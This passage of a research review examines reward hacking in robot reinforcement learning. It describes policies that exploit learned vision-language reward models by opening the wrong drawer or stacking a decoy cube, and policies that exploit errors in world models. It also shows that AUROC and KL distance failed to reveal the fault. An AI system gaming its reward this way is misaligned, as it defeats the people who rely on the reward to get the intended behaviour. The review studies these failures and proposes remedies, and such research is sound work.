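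The training labels come from the order of the frames. A frame 30% of the way through a demonstration counts as 0.3 progress, so nobody has to label it by hand.

This shortcut doesn't work for failed attempts, in which a robot may make progress and then undo it. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds comparisons between whole videos. The 4-billion-parameter model, also called Robometer, takes eight frames and predicts progress and the probability of success at each one. The training data include over a million robot and human videos, many of them failures. Some examples pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set the progress to zero.

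Vision-language models without this training can be easy to exploit. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used one as a success detector for a simulated nut-assembly task. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. On a pick-and-place task, the detector marked 26.1% of unfinished clips as successes. A second model rewrote the instruction, using three demonstrations to check for errors. False positives on those demonstrations fell to zero, but the detector missed 31.2% of true successes. Policies trained with rewritten instructions generally did better. *VLAW* (2026) used a simpler method to reduce false positives, counting an attempt as a success only when its reward model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

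The failure that Gumbsch and colleagues describe is easy to notice because true success stays at zero, but a fault is harder to spot when true success is rising.

### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied forgetting) found such a fault. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it started partly open. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The team determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of drawer positions, which the reward model never received.

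The policy was a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations. PPO fine-tuned its whole denoising network for 40 iterations of 126 episodes, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. Control runs had the same starting policy and training budget, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened. The team evaluated every policy on the same 512 random seeds:

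| Training reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Training with Robometer as the reward raised the wrong-object failure rate by 9.2 percentage points more than training with the true reward did (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result. The fault isn't specific to Robometer, because it also appeared with RoboReward-8B, a model from *RoboReward* (2026) that rates attempts from 1 to 5.

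The increase in wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. The team repeated the experiment from a second starting policy, the "warm start", which already had some training against learned rewards. Over five Robometer runs, 189 attempts that had failed in other ways became wrong-object failures, compared with 45 that had succeeded. Another 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes.

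Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-object rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object rate between the two rewards has an interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the effect carried over to hardware, but its size there is uncertain.

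### An accuracy figure that hid the fault

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914, but its AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

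$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914=0.850.$$

If every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

To test what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot successfully opening the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, up from 0.68 with the correct instruction. Videos in which the robot had opened the top drawer by mistake scored only 0.60, even though they matched the new instruction. Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from a different task, but not which drawer the instruction meant. Its training on mismatched instructions had evidently not taught this distinction. They recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object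 in the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more frequent?

The exponential tilt that describes the optimal penalised policy also explains why both outcomes grew. If $p_c$ is the probability of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ its average reward and $\bar r$ the average over all attempts, then at the start of optimisation

$$\frac{d\ln p_c}{d(1/\beta)}=\bar r_c-\bar r.$$

An outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with. It doesn't have to score above success.

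On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. Here is the tilt at β = 0.5, treating every attempt within an outcome as having that outcome's average score:

| Outcome | Before | Score | Before × $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$ | After rescaling | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.619 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
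| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.478 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.985 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

The value of β is illustrative, so the close match in size is partly luck. The direction doesn't depend much on β. Most attempts score low, and optimisation shifts probability from them to both successes and wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a task where they could make predictions before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. With a near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. The team therefore predicted more wrong-object stacks only when the decoy was there:

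| Placement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the placement with both decoy colours, the policy chose one position for both colours. Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the target's position was the better choice overall.

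When the near-red decoy came first, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two would have wrongly predicted more decoy stacks. They disappeared because they competed with target stacks, which averaged 0.73. Using the rule therefore requires knowing which of the policy's behaviours compete with each other, and a mistake about this can reverse the prediction.

The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine studies that used it to check a reward. Seven of those predictions were made before training, but the one for the main drawer result was made afterwards. The tilt is less reliable for the size of a change. For one control reward, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but training produced only 16. The check needs labels for only 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, while a single training run uses 5,040 attempts.

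### When success falls again

Success only rose in the main drawer experiment, whereas language models' gold scores typically rise and then fall, but the same tilt can produce both patterns.

The warm-start policy makes this clear, because Robometer scored its wrong-object failures *above* its successes, at 0.70 and 0.63. Other failures averaged about 0.13. With the same simplification as before, stronger optimisation gives:

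| β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

At first both outcomes replace low-scoring failures. Once those have nearly gone, wrong-object failures can grow only at the expense of successes.

Luo and colleagues observed this decline in a simpler setup, where training could only change which of 24 fixed noise inputs a frozen diffusion policy received. In two GRPO runs on the drawer task, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Robometer's average score more than doubled. These runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, but the KL divergence from a uniform choice among 24 options is at most ln 24, or 3.2 nats, so the penalty could never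 exceed 0.13.

Whether true reward rose in the main experiment also depends on how harmful it is for the robot to act on the wrong drawer. If success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure −1 and any other failure 0, Robometer training lowered the average true reward from 0.03 to 0.02, while training on the true reward raised it to 0.15. If both kinds of failure are worth 0, the Robometer run looks like a clear improvement.

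### Distance from the start gave no warning

The team measured how far each policy had moved, using the path KL over the five denoising steps of each decision:

| Starting policy | Training reward | KL per decision | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Robometer | 2.46 nats | +10.2 points |
| Demonstrations only | True drawer opening | 2.33 nats | +1.9 points |
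| Warm start | Robometer | 2.15 nats | +3.8 points |
| Warm start | Success classifier | 2.45 nats | −1.1 points |

No KL threshold would have picked out the faulty policies. Among individual runs that started from demonstrations, the KL values of faulty and non-faulty policies overlapped. Among runs from the warm start, the policies that didn't learn the fault had moved slightly further. Each demonstration row combines eight runs, and the success classifier in the last row learned from the simulator's outcome labels.

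KL was a poor guide here because nearly all of it came from changes in the policy's denoising and movement that don't affect which of the three outcomes occurs. An episode has 75 decisions, so 2.46 nats per decision comes to about 185 nats. The shift between the three outcomes accounts for only about 0.1 nats of that.

A tighter KL limit would have slowed the rise in wrong-object failures without preventing it. In the warm-start runs, these failures had risen by 0.7 points at 0.46 nats and by 3.8 points at 2.15 nats, while success had risen by 1.1 and 8.4 points respectively. A KL penalty restrains rare behaviour most, but the demonstration-trained policy was already opening the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven.

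### Putting the other objects back

Since a wrong-object failure earns its score by moving an object that the instruction doesn't name, Luo and colleagues removed that movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, their *re-rendered reward* works as follows:

1. Restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames.
2. Put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started.
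3. Render the images again and have Robometer score them with the original instruction.

In the new images, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer looks like one that opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the score for successes barely changed.

Training on this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, changes similar to those produced by the true reward. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused wrong-object stacks, these fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the drawer policies had an 18.3% success rate and a 10.8% wrong-object rate.

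Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, and neither did giving zero reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

The re-rendered reward needs a simulator during training. It also does not penalise side effects, so a robot that opens the right drawer but knocks something over gets the same score as one that opens it and disturbs nothing else.

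### Rewording the instruction

Some reward models also score the same video differently when only the wording of the instruction changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,390 real-robot videos with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. When rewordings switched between describing the action and describing the goal, the same video received both a failing score (1 or 2 out of 5) and a passing one (4 or 5) in 61% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure for RoboReward-8B was 11%. The three general-purpose models are no longer the strongest available, but larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably help in the tests.

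Models with more contradictions also made worse choices when picking the best of 20 attempts. Across 11 models, the correlation between contradictions and lost progress was 0.88. Averaging scores over several rewordings reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them. The study didn't train policies, but in a training run that keeps one wording throughout, an unlucky choice of wording would consistently bias the reward.

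A consistent reward model isn't necessarily safe to optimise against. RoboReward-8B was among the most consistent models in these tests, yet in Luo and colleagues' experiment it increased wrong-object failures as much as Robometer did.

### Exploiting a learned world model

A policy trained in a *world model* can also exploit that model's errors. In robotics, a world model is often a video generator that predicts the next camera images from recent images and the robot's actions. Training in one saves time on real robots, but the generator may show a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, and even a perfectly accurate reward model would then reward the grasp.

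In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a policy's success inside a world model with its success in the simulator the model imitated. While the world model stayed fixed, imagined success could keep rising as success in the simulator lagged behind. They attribute the gap partly to drift, because the world model had learned from the starting policy's attempts, but the trained policy acted differently.

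Updating the world model with attempts from the partly trained policy brought the two curves closer together. Final success averaged 82.5% over two sets of tasks when the model used 1,500 attempts from the starting policy and 1,000 from the newer one, compared with 77.5% when all 2,500 came from the starting policy. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) updates its world model with the same aim, while *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises the parts of imagined attempts that contain severe errors.

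More accurate world models also produced better policies on real robots. In *GroundedDream* (2026), success over four tasks was 31% before reinforcement learning, 39% after training in an ordinary world model and 51% after training in one with better-matched physics. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), policies trained in a repaired world model succeeded in 76.5% of trials, compared with 46.0% for those trained in the original, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. The weaker policies may have exploited errors in their world models, or the models may have been too inaccurate for the policies to learn anything useful. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.8 points on one set of tasks with its least accurate world model, and 33.4 points with a more accurate one.

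In *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) propose keeping the policy near its pretrained behaviour to limit this kind of exploitation, but they haven't tested this yet. The case for staying close is stronger here than on the drawer task, since a world model's predictions tend to get worse as the policy's actions move away from the model's training data. Jiang and colleagues' results support that reasoning, but don't show whether a KL penalty would work as well as fresh data, because the training objective had no KL term.
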